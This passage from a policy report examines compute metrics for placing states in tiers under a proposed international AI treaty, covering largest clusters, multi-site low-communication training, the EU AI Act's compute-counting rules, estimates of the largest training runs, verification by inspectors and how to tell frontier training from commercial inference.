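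Meta's run allows a rough check of the formula, which gives 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for 16,384 H100s over 54 days. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the whole training, which may have lasted longer than the 54 days in which it counted failures.

The formula limits the size of a run only if something limits its duration. A cluster of 50,000 H100s reaches 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 200 days and one of 25,000 in 400 days. Developers seldom wait that long, because a slow run can lose to a competitor who starts later with better chips, better algorithms and more money. Rahman uses a model that puts the longest worthwhile run at

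*T* = 1 / (*g*ₕ + *g*ₛ + *g*ᵢ)

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, software efficiency and spending. At current rates these grow by factors of 1.37, 3 and 3.5 a year. Their natural logarithms are 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, which add up to 2.67, so *T* is 0.375 years, or about four and a half months. The smallest cluster that can reach 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time has about 73,000 H100s.

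A treaty that slowed AI progress would weaken this limit. Rahman assumes that under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, hardware would improve by 6% a year, software by 50% and spending by 3%. The longest worthwhile run would then last about 740 days, and 13,500 H100s could reach the same total compute. A tier threshold based on today's pace could therefore be about five times too high once the treaty worked as intended.

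Cluster size is also a better guide to which states can lead than to which can reach a given level. Rahman cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform that much computation in 19 days, and a cluster of 20,000 could do it in just over three months. So if the treaty is meant to monitor every state that could train a model like GPT-5, the threshold has to be far below the size of the leading clusters.

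### Training across several sites

The argument for the metric also assumes that chips must be close together to train one model, which is no longer strictly true. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training across several large data centers from decentralised training, which pools many smaller machines over the internet. This matters for tiers because a state with several big campuses needs only the first kind, which is easier.

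Google DeepMind has already trained models across more than one campus, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a much larger hypothetical run, using 10 GW across about a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres, while Rahman's summary gives 23 sites and 4,800 km of fibre. But Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first, which suggests that one large campus is still more convenient where power is available.

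Newer methods work over much slower links. The best known is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication training". Each site keeps its own copy of the model and trains it for a number of steps, *H*, without contacting the others. The sites then exchange their changes, average them and continue from the result. With *H* at 50, they communicate a fiftieth as often as in ordinary training, and they can also compress what they send. INTELLECT-1, a startup project, synchronised its sites only once every 38 minutes, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

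Models trained this way perform well at the scales researchers have tried. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), trained on eight groups of chips running independently, matched conventionally trained models at every size. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports a 12-billion-parameter model trained with the same method across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Those links are too slow to meet either the executive order's network condition or MIRI's 25 Gbit/s. MIRI's definition would still cover the four sites together because they were doing joint work.

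These experiments are small by frontier standards. Training the 9-billion-parameter model on 141 billion tokens (pieces of text) took 7.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, by the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token. The estimate for GPT-5 is nearly 9,000 times larger. The largest published DiLoCo-type run that Rahman identifies, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1/140 of the GPT-5 estimate. Its chips spent 94.5% of the time computing, and the model matched Meta's older Llama-2-70B with substantially less training text.

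Rahman's model estimates what larger runs would lose. It multiplies several efficiency factors, each between 0 and 1:

- Infrequent synchronisation costs about 2 to 10%. For a model of 250 billion parameters and *H* at 50, the factor is about 0.91.
- Compression of the exchanged updates costs about 1%.
- Averaging copies that have drifted apart is usually the largest cost. This factor ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15, getting worse with more copies and better with larger models.
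- Splitting one copy of the model between sites adds a further loss.

For very small sites on household-speed connections, the combined efficiency is about 80% with 2 sites, 60% with 7, 37% with 34 and 26% with 101. A state linking a few large campuses by fibre should do at least as well as the first two figures, since it would have few copies and much faster links. However, Rahman fitted the factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, so the estimates for larger runs are extrapolations.

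Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that internet-based training is growing about 20-fold a year and is technically feasible at frontier scale, but that the developers using it are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. That obstacle would not apply to a government that already has several hundred thousand chips in national data centers.

China shows how much difference linking could make. Epoch AI puts four Chinese sites at 123,000 H100e (Bayin Ulanqab), 81,000 (Horinger), 53,000 (Wuhu) and 48,000 (Ulanqab). Together they have 305,000, and at 80% efficiency they could do the work of a single cluster of about 244,000, about twice the largest of them. The sites use different chips, but Rahman reports that the newest version of DiLoCo can combine different chip types in one run. The five largest American sites total about 4.9 million H100e, so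 linking would not bring China any closer to the United States, but it could well change the order of states that are closer together.

### Splitting sites and counting them together

Suppose a treaty's top tier starts at a single cluster of 100,000 H100e. A state planning a campus of 120,000 could build two of 60,000 instead and stay in the tier below, though it would lose some efficiency. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a similar practice called "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a run among cloud providers to keep each part below a reporting threshold. The name comes from the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks. Rahman concludes that low-bandwidth training leaves a gap in rules that cover only individual clusters.

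The obvious reply is to count linked sites as one, as MIRI's joint-work condition and the new American export rule on linked data centers do. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that fears about decentralized training are overstated, because only around a dozen companies own the data centers, however many there are. An agency could start by adding up the compute at each company's sites, and it would have few companies to question.

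Adding up compute by owner works less well where a government can order competing companies to cooperate. Huawei owns the chips at Horinger, and ByteDance may own those at Bayin Ulanqab, though Epoch AI marks that attribution as speculative. If the attribution is correct, an ownership rule would count the two sites separately even if Beijing had the companies use both to train one model.

Links between sites are hard to detect from outside. Satellite images show buildings but not the connections between them, and a fibre cable between two cities may carry ordinary traffic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that sites of around 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run, so it recommends tracking chips more than data centers. It also proposes limiting the data that can flow in and out of a group of chips. For instance, a group of 128 chips could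 have fast internal links and an external connection just large enough for the text of users' questions and answers. Inspectors who had confirmed such a limit could reasonably treat the group as separate from every other. The limit would have to be strict, though, because the newest training methods exchange so little data.

Without such limits, a cautious agency would have to count all the sites that a state could link, which would give a figure close to the national total of computing speed. The largest cluster is a distinct metric only to the extent that distance still makes it harder for a state to use its sites together.

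### Visibility of the largest sites

Outsiders can estimate a state's largest cluster more easily than its total compute. An analyst who overlooks forty small data centers will get the total wrong but may still get the largest cluster right. The biggest sites are also the hardest to hide, and a hidden site affects the metric only if it is larger than the largest known one. Outsiders cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. A site in that range would not change the figure for the United States, but it could double France's.

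The disadvantage is that a state's placement depends on a single estimate, with no other sites to average out an error. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's site at Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e (*AI data centers updates*). Its power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW. Epoch AI cut the compute figure because its analysts now believe the site holds a mixture of chips, including many slower ones.

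The record for the largest site also rises quickly. Epoch AI lists a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, as the largest in August 2024, with 80,000 H100e. The first Colossus passed it within a month, with 100,000, and had doubled in size by February 2025. An Amazon site built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, became the largest in June 2025, with 300,000. Colossus 2 now has about 18 times the H100e that Papillion had. Measured at 8 bits, Papillion was already well over the threshold in the 2023 executive order, and Colossus 2 is at 29 times that threshold.

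Ranking by power sometimes gives a different leader. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put New Carlisle first on 6 November, at 1,037 MW, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 MW. Epoch AI's newest figure for Colossus 2 is 1,246 MW. These changes do not affect tiers while all the leading sites are in the United States. But for a state with few sites, opening one new site can suddenly multiply its value.

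### The largest site in each of the five states

Public estimates describe sites, and the largest networked cluster within each may be smaller.

| State | Largest known site | H100e | IT power | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | company filing, images, cooling equipment |
| Malaysia | DayOne Nusajaya, Johor | 584,000 | 473 MW | images and company figures for 282,000, the rest assumed |
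| China | VNET Bayin Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | 123,000 | 221 MW | cooling equipment and assumed chip type |
| France | Mistral, Bruyères-le-Châtel | about 45,000 | 44 MW | Nvidia's count of its chips |
| United Arab Emirates | Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | 0 or 253,000 | 0 or 200 MW | expected opening on 1 December 2026 |

The metric puts Malaysia well ahead of China, although China has about two million H100e in all and trains its own frontier models. Several things could explain this. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) counts as operating four buildings with a total of about 302,000 H100e, because they looked nearly complete in spring and should have been ready by October. Without them the site has 282,000, still more than twice as many as China's largest cluster. The buildings may also serve separate customers. If each of the four newest is a separate cluster, the largest has only about 75,000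 H100e and Malaysia falls behind China. Nobody has publicly identified the owner of the chips, who may be foreign or may rent them to a foreign developer.

China's figure could equally be too low. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) projects that the site will reach 388,000 H100e in the third quarter of 2027, and other Chinese operators may have large clusters they do not publicise. American export controls also affect the ranking, because Malaysia's Nusajaya site has Nvidia's recent B300 chips while Bayin Ulanqab appears to use Huawei's Ascend 910C. Nusajaya has about twice the electrical power of Bayin Ulanqab but nearly five times the computing speed.

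For France, Nvidia reports that the AI developer Mistral has 18,000 "GB200 systems" running in its first deployment. This could mean 18,000 or 36,000 GPUs, because Nvidia also uses the name GB200 for a module with two GPUs. At the ratio Epoch AI uses for Colossus 2, 18,000 GPUs are worth about 45,000 H100e and would need about 39 MW, which fits the 44 MW that Nvidia gives for the site. 36,000 GPUs would need far more power than the site has. France would therefore be slightly below the executive order's old threshold even at 8 bits.

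The Emirates' value on this metric depends on two buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) listed no operating compute in mid-November and estimated that the first 200 MW would open on 1 December, but its latest satellite image is from November 2025. If the estimate is right, the country went from having no known large cluster to having one twice the size of China's largest within two weeks.

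## Measuring the largest training run

The largest training run is the most computation, in FLOP, that any developer in a state has used to train one model. Unlike cluster size, it measures what a state has trained rather than what it could train. Chips used only to serve customers don't count toward it. All four treaty proposals with numerical thresholds limit training runs, and the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, also has a numerical threshold for training compute.

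### What belongs to a run

Developers train a language model in stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. During post-training, developers refine it with selected examples and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts it to make successful behaviour more likely. Many developers also use AI models to generate synthetic training data. Before and between these stages, developers run experiments, some of which fail.

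*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-review article by Pistillo and colleagues, notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and that estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run. Leaving out post-training used to make little difference, because until around September 2024 most language models took about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). But *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) puts post-training at about 20% of DeepSeek-R1's training compute.

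Reinforcement learning also raises the question of whether to count the model's practice attempts. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. According to Erben and colleagues, it used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and only about 10¹¹ to learn from it. Counting only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the computation.

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act include detailed rules for counting compute. Developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with several exceptions.

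| Work | Counts toward the total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | yes |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merged into this one | yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | no |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | no |
| Evaluations and safety tests | no |
| Training a "parent" model from which this one learned | no |
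| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | no |

If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and keeps the best 10, all 100 count toward the training run's compute total. A developer could apparently lower that total by publishing the data.

These rules suit a regulator that wants to judge one product, but a treaty would need different rules for assigning states to tiers. If a company uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model and abandons it because the results are poor, the computation presumably falls under the exemption for research that taught the developers something without improving the released model. But the run is strong evidence that the state can train models at that scale, so a tier metric should include it.

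### Counting from the model and from the hardware

An analyst who knows a model's design can estimate its training compute from the number of parameters, *P*, and the number of training tokens, *D*:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

The formula multiplies by six because, for each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, *P* is the number used per token.

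The other method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, utilisation and the length of the run, as in the previous section. If the same model took 66 days on 16,000 H100s at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the result is again 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of real estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They propose that developers report both estimates and use the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which is typically within about 20% of each. A larger disagreement would be a reason to investigate.

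One of the European Commission's examples would probably fail that check. In it, an unnamed language model with one billion parameters took 370,000 hours of H100 time to train. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission calculates 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The parameter formula would give the same answer only if the developer had trained the model on about 108 trillion tokens, three times the largest dataset in the Commission's other examples. The chips probably ran far below 50% utilisation, or spent much of the time on work that the formula leaves out.

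### The threshold in the EU's AI Act

Under the AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks it might pose to society, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, helps decide whether a model is "general-purpose".

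Developers may use any estimation method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A training run declared at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold.

The European Commission also has developers count every operation equally, regardless of its precision. This avoids the choice of unit that made such a difference to China's total computing speed. But a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can double the recorded size of a run without using more chips or time.

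By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP and 22 more that may have reached it. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ because the present one captures older models that probably pose no such risk. They think compute thresholds work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, rather than for tracking a fixed level of capability. A tier metric has to pick out states in much the same way.

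### How closely training compute tracks capability

The case for the metric starts from scaling laws, which describe a regular relationship between training compute and a model's errors. Erben and colleagues reproduce a comparison of 231 language models in which those with larger training runs predicted text better. They cite Heim and Koessler (2024) for the view that this relationship makes training compute a valuable measure for governing frontier models.

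Pistillo and colleagues also describe practical advantages of compute thresholds in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Training requires compute, and developers can estimate the amount in advance and others can verify it afterwards. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies, which cannot afford such runs. But they recommend using the threshold only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, because compute is an imprecise guide to how much harm a model could do.

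Using the largest training run to assign tiers also has the advantage of excluding commercial services by definition. A million chips running chatbots for customers would not count toward a state's tier.

However, the most capable model no longer always has the largest training run. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although it performed better on many useful tasks. New reasoning techniques let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match one with $200 million of pre-training. OpenAI probably applied these techniques to a smaller model because it lacked the time, data and experimental compute to do the same with one as large as GPT-4.5.

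Two published estimates seem to contradict this conclusion. Epoch AI's list gives GPT-4.5 as 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly less than the 6.6 × 10²⁵ that Rahman cites for GPT-5. But the GPT-4.5 figure is a rough estimate based on the model's benchmark scores. Epoch AI's later article puts the cost of training GPT-4.5 only slightly below the roughly $500 million for xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, even the $200 million in the illustration would buy about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the GPT-5 estimate.

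An estimate that infers compute from benchmark scores relies on the assumption that compute tracks capability, so it cannot help test whether that assumption is true.

GPT-5 may turn out to be an exception. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had learned to scale up post-training, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. This is consistent with the prediction but doesn't confirm it, because the size of a run can't be calculated from the number of chips alone.

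Smaller models can come close to much larger ones in particular subjects. Stanford HAI reports that Olmo 3.1 Think, with 32 billion parameters, performs comparably to Grok 4 on several benchmarks, including a mathematics competition. Grok 4 has about 3 trillion parameters. These are selected tests, however. Erben and colleagues find that smaller models seem less flexible across subjects than larger ones, and still regard training compute as the best measure available before a model is in use.

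### Experiments and learning from stronger models

Measuring only the largest run also leaves out most of the computation used to develop a model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on final runs with their total spending on research compute.

| Company | Research compute spending | Share for final training runs |
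|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. The share of operations may be higher than the share of money, because chips tend to stand idle more during experiments than during a carefully planned final run. All three shares are uncertain. MiniMax's, for instance, would fall to about 12% without one family of video models.

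Two states could therefore record equally large runs while one did many times as much research as the other. The state that did more research would be better placed to find the next improvement in training methods, but the other could still catch up with little compute by copying what worked, without repeating the experiments.

Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, further reduces the compute needed to catch up. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax obtained more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models for this purpose. Under the Commission's rules, the compute used to train the stronger model does not count toward the new one. If the stronger model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the new one took 5 × 10²⁴, the new model's state would record only a hundredth of the stronger model's compute, however similar the two models were.

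Whether this is an error depends on the treaty's purpose. A state that can only distil models depends on others to build better ones first, so a treaty concerned with who leads in AI could reasonably place it in a lower tier. The lower tier would be unreasonable if the treaty were meant to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, because a distilled model might have those capabilities too.

### Yearly gains in efficiency

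Even without distillation, the compute needed for a given capability falls each year as developers improve their algorithms and data. Rahman uses a factor of 3 a year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months, a factor of about 2.5 a year. Other estimates put the factor at 16 to 60 a year.

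How long a threshold lasts depends on how fast efficiency improves. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ in about two years. The same drop will take ten months if efficiency improves 16-fold a year, and under seven months if it improves 60-fold. Negotiators could keep up with the slowest rate by revising the threshold annually, but they could hardly keep up with the fastest.

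Part of the disagreement may come from one-off advances. If reasoning techniques cut the necessary pre-training tenfold in a year when other methods improved threefold, the combined gain would be 30-fold, which is within the higher range. A rate based on such a year would be a misleading forecast for the next ten years.

Leading developers use their savings to train larger models. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A threshold meant to single out the leading states would have to rise at about that rate.

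### What outsiders can estimate

A data center used to train models looks much like one used to serve customers, so outsiders rely mainly on what developers disclose. Developers disclose very little about the largest models. Stanford HAI finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times of several of their most resource-intensive recent models. It concludes that nobody can fully substantiate how American and Chinese training compute have compared in recent years.

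Companies occasionally confirm an upper limit on a model's training compute. The writer Ethan Mollick reports, in a note that Willison (2025) reproduces, that Anthropic contacted him to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Epoch AI used such comments on cost to place the model's training compute between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, a nearly tenfold range.

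When even hints are missing, Epoch AI fits a curve to the benchmark scores of models with known compute and uses it to estimate the compute of the unknown model. To test the method, it left out models whose compute it knew and estimated their compute from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5. DeepSeek-V2, for example, took 10²⁴ FLOP, and the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models, which gain performance from extra computation while answering, so it is of little help with the newest systems. It also could not work for a secret model with no published scores.

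No credible public estimate appears to exist for any closed frontier model of 2026. The parameter formula can't be used for GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size, according to Artificial Analysis. The hardware formula requires the number of chips, the training time and the numerical precision. If OpenAI used 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors at 40% utilisation, the run would have used about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP after 30 days of 16-bit training, or 2.6 × 10²⁷ after 150 days of 8-bit training. The chip count can also be misread. Brockman refers to GPUs, but PC Gamer describes the hardware as more than 100,000 server racks, which would hold over seven million GPUs at 72 per rack.

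Selective disclosure also affects who seems to lead. As of September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. Its developer, xAI (now SpaceXAI), has disclosed more about its hardware than its rivals have. *Compute-intensive models*, a table of large training runs, bases its figure of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3 partly on the training time of a cluster of 100,000 H100s. OpenAI, Google or Anthropic may well have completed larger runs that outsiders cannot estimate. Under a treaty, a state could lower the value recorded for its largest run by having its developers stop publishing.

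### What access would add

Inspectors with access to data centers could check declared runs much more closely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a procedure that draws on work by Shavit (2023):

1. Each data center keeps a log of what its chips did and when.
2. Inspectors choose samples of the declared work and run them again in a data center that both sides trust. If the results match, the log is probably accurate for those samples.
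3. The operator accounts for the remaining chip time and shows that too little is unexplained for a prohibited run.

The last step is more demanding for states with more chips. An H100 at 40% of its 16-bit speed performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. That is 4% of the chip-hours a state with 20,000 H100s has in a year, but only 0.04% of what China has with roughly two million H100e. Inspectors would have to account for more than 99.9% of China's chip-hours to rule out one run of that size, but 98% would be enough for a run as large as Grok 4's. A higher threshold therefore makes verification easier as well as less intrusive.

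Several parts of the procedure do not work reliably yet. No data center exists that rivals would both trust with their model secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also lists unsolved technical problems:

- An operator could design code and data to pass for ordinary work when inspectors run them again. Researchers still have to develop tests that would catch this.
- Inspectors need to know how efficiently a declared job should run. If an operator claims 30% utilisation for a job that could reach 40%, a quarter of the chip time is free for something else.
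- Power meters and other sensors could help to check the total, but they would need tamper-proof enclosures and better models of how much power each kind of work uses.
- Devices could record the data that chips exchange, yet nobody can so far prove from such records that a cluster did only the declared work.

The report describes a plausible way to address every problem it identifies, but predicts that states could get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programs and staff interviews could start sooner, though how well they would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to the state committing it.

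Cloud companies could provide a less intrusive check. Erben and colleagues point out that these companies have records of how much hardware a customer used and for how long, and could use them to estimate the size of a run without seeing the model. Governments might need new laws to obtain these records, and the companies may resist because of their duty of confidentiality to customers. The method would also miss developers that own their chips.

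### A tier that comes after the run

Under this metric, a state moves to a higher tier only after its developers have completed a large training run. By then, they may have trained the model under the light inspections meant for states without such models. A state could also hold hundreds of thousands of idle chips and still score zero on this metric.

A state's largest training run could grow quickly. If the networks at Malaysia's Nusajaya site allowed its roughly 282,000 H100e to work together at 40% of their 16-bit speed, the site would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 25 hours and match the compute of Grok 4's training run in 52 days.

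A duty to declare runs in advance would help only with honest states, because a state that planned to break the treaty would give no notice. EU developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend notice once a company has settled how many chips a run will get, typically three to four weeks before training starts, though they also write that developers would typically be certain only one to three weeks before. Either interval is short for arranging a new level of inspection for a whole country.

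Conversely, a state whose developers had trained one large model would stay in a high tier even if it later dismantled its clusters, because a maximum never falls. The parties could count only the runs of the past two or three years, but the developers would still know how to train large models after that period.

### The largest runs by developers in the five states

The table gives the largest public estimates according to where the developer is based, wherever the chips were.

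| State | Model | Training compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Grok 4 (xAI) | about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | largest known run as of September 2026 |
| China | GLM-4-Plus (Z.ai) | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | benchmark scores |
| France | Mistral Large 2 (Mistral) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | training cluster, benchmark scores and an earlier model |
| United Arab Emirates | none known above 10²⁵ FLOP | unknown | absence from Epoch AI's list |
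| Malaysia | none known above 10²⁵ FLOP | unknown | absence from Epoch AI's list |

All the entries except Grok 4 come from Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, and newer models have probably overtaken some of them. Mistral's 18,000 GB200s, for example, could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation, seven times the figure for Mistral Large 2.

China and France are closer together on this metric than on the others. The ratio is 1.7, which is less than the average error of the benchmark method used to estimate the Chinese figure. ByteDance's Doubao-pro, for which Epoch AI has a more precise estimate based on parameters and data, took 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only about a fifth more than the French model. Yet China has at least four times as much total computing speed as France. Adding up each country's runs instead of taking the largest would separate the two more clearly. Poleg, who sums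 Epoch AI's estimates by country, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of the frontier training compute in the database.

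## Telling frontier development from commercial inference

A data center of H100s can train a frontier model one month, answer customers' questions the next and then rank advertisements. Its chip count, computing speed, power capacity and cluster size are the same for all three uses, so these metrics measure a state's potential to develop frontier models. Drafters who want tiers to follow frontier development have to decide how much a state's current use of its chips should matter, and find out whether anyone can observe that use.

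Frontier development and commercial work can each involve both training and inference. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Meta uses thousands of GPUs to train the models that recommend posts and advertisements. This is not frontier development. A developer that uses a finished model to write practice problems for its successor is running inference as part of frontier development. Instruments can at best tell training from inference, so an agency would still have to judge what the work is for.

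### Who used the world's AI compute in 2025

Epoch AI estimates how much compute five frontier developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference together. The last column compares each figure with 16 million H100e, the upper estimate of the compute running worldwide.

| Developer | H100e | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
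| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

The five central estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the total. If only 12 million H100e were running, the share would be 51%. Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. This is likely, but it depends on how quickly data centers install new chips. Epoch AI suggests that much of the rest went to smaller language model developers, to companies running models that anyone can download, and to AI for video, biology, robotics and recommendations.

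Some of these estimates are much firmer than others. OpenAI published its own power capacity, while the figure for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo to investors from OpenAI, a competitor, that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI starts from the chips that each company owns and estimates what share its frontier lab uses.

Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025. Part of that half still runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's work accounts for 35% of the cloud half (with a 90% interval of 20 to 61%) and 57% of the internal half (40 to 81%):

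DeepMind's share = 0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57 = 0.46

The interval for the combined share is 32 to 67%. The rest serves outside cloud customers and products such as search, maps and advertising.

Epoch AI estimates that Meta's lab gets about 52% of the company's operating compute, with an interval of 33 to 81%. The evidence for this estimate is thin. Analysts remarked on a podcast in mid-2025 that 50 to 60% of Meta's GPUs ran recommendation systems, and SemiAnalysis estimated that about half of the compute Meta added that year went to the lab. If outsiders are this unsure about a listed American company, they would know even less about a state that wanted to hide how it used its chips.

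Frontier developers also use much of their own compute to serve customers. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from press reports of documents the company had shown to investors. These listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so research cost $2 billion in 2024, and research and training together cost $5 billion, almost three-quarters of the total. In 2025, research and training together cost about as much as inference, at roughly $8 billion each.

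Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025. The company's gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue implies that inference cost $2.7 billion, so research and training took about 60% of its compute spending. If spending is a fair guide to computing capacity, OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 1.6 million H100e for research and training at the end of 2025, a tenth of the capacity running worldwide.

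If final training runs made up a tenth of OpenAI's research spending in 2025, as they did in 2024, they accounted for only about 5% of its total compute spending that year.

These shares can change quickly. OpenAI's research compute roughly tripled in a year, but its compute for customers grew even faster, so research fell from three-quarters of its compute to a half. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two leading developers together start with 20% of the world's compute. Their compute quadruples every year while the world total triples, so they have about 80% within five years. If a treaty assumed a fixed commercial share for every state, that assumption would soon be wrong.

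It would also lack data for most states. All five companies are American, and Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* does not yet cover Chinese developers.

### Hardware that suits one use

An agency could sometimes infer from the hardware how a state is using its compute. MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verification explains that most chips that run AI models can also train them, but a market is growing for chips specialised for inference, such as Groq's. These would probably be inefficient at pre-training, if they could do it at all. MIRI warns that a determined state might still use them for it, so MIRI would prefer chips designed to be unable to train models.

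Memory gives a weaker clue. A state that owns mostly H20s, which suit inference better than training, can serve more customers than its total in H100e suggests. It could still train models on them, but more slowly.

Training and inference also differ in their networking needs. A small group of chips can hold a complete copy of a model and answer questions on its own, so the limits on external data flow discussed earlier would hamper training far more than inference. If nobody can tamper with these limits, they keep working after the inspectors leave, whereas an operator can change the software at any time.

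### Classifying work from power and traffic

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. At each step, the chips in a large cluster exchange results, which takes less power than calculating, so the cluster's power draw rises and falls about once a second. Inference doesn't have this steady rhythm, because customers' requests arrive at irregular times and vary in length.

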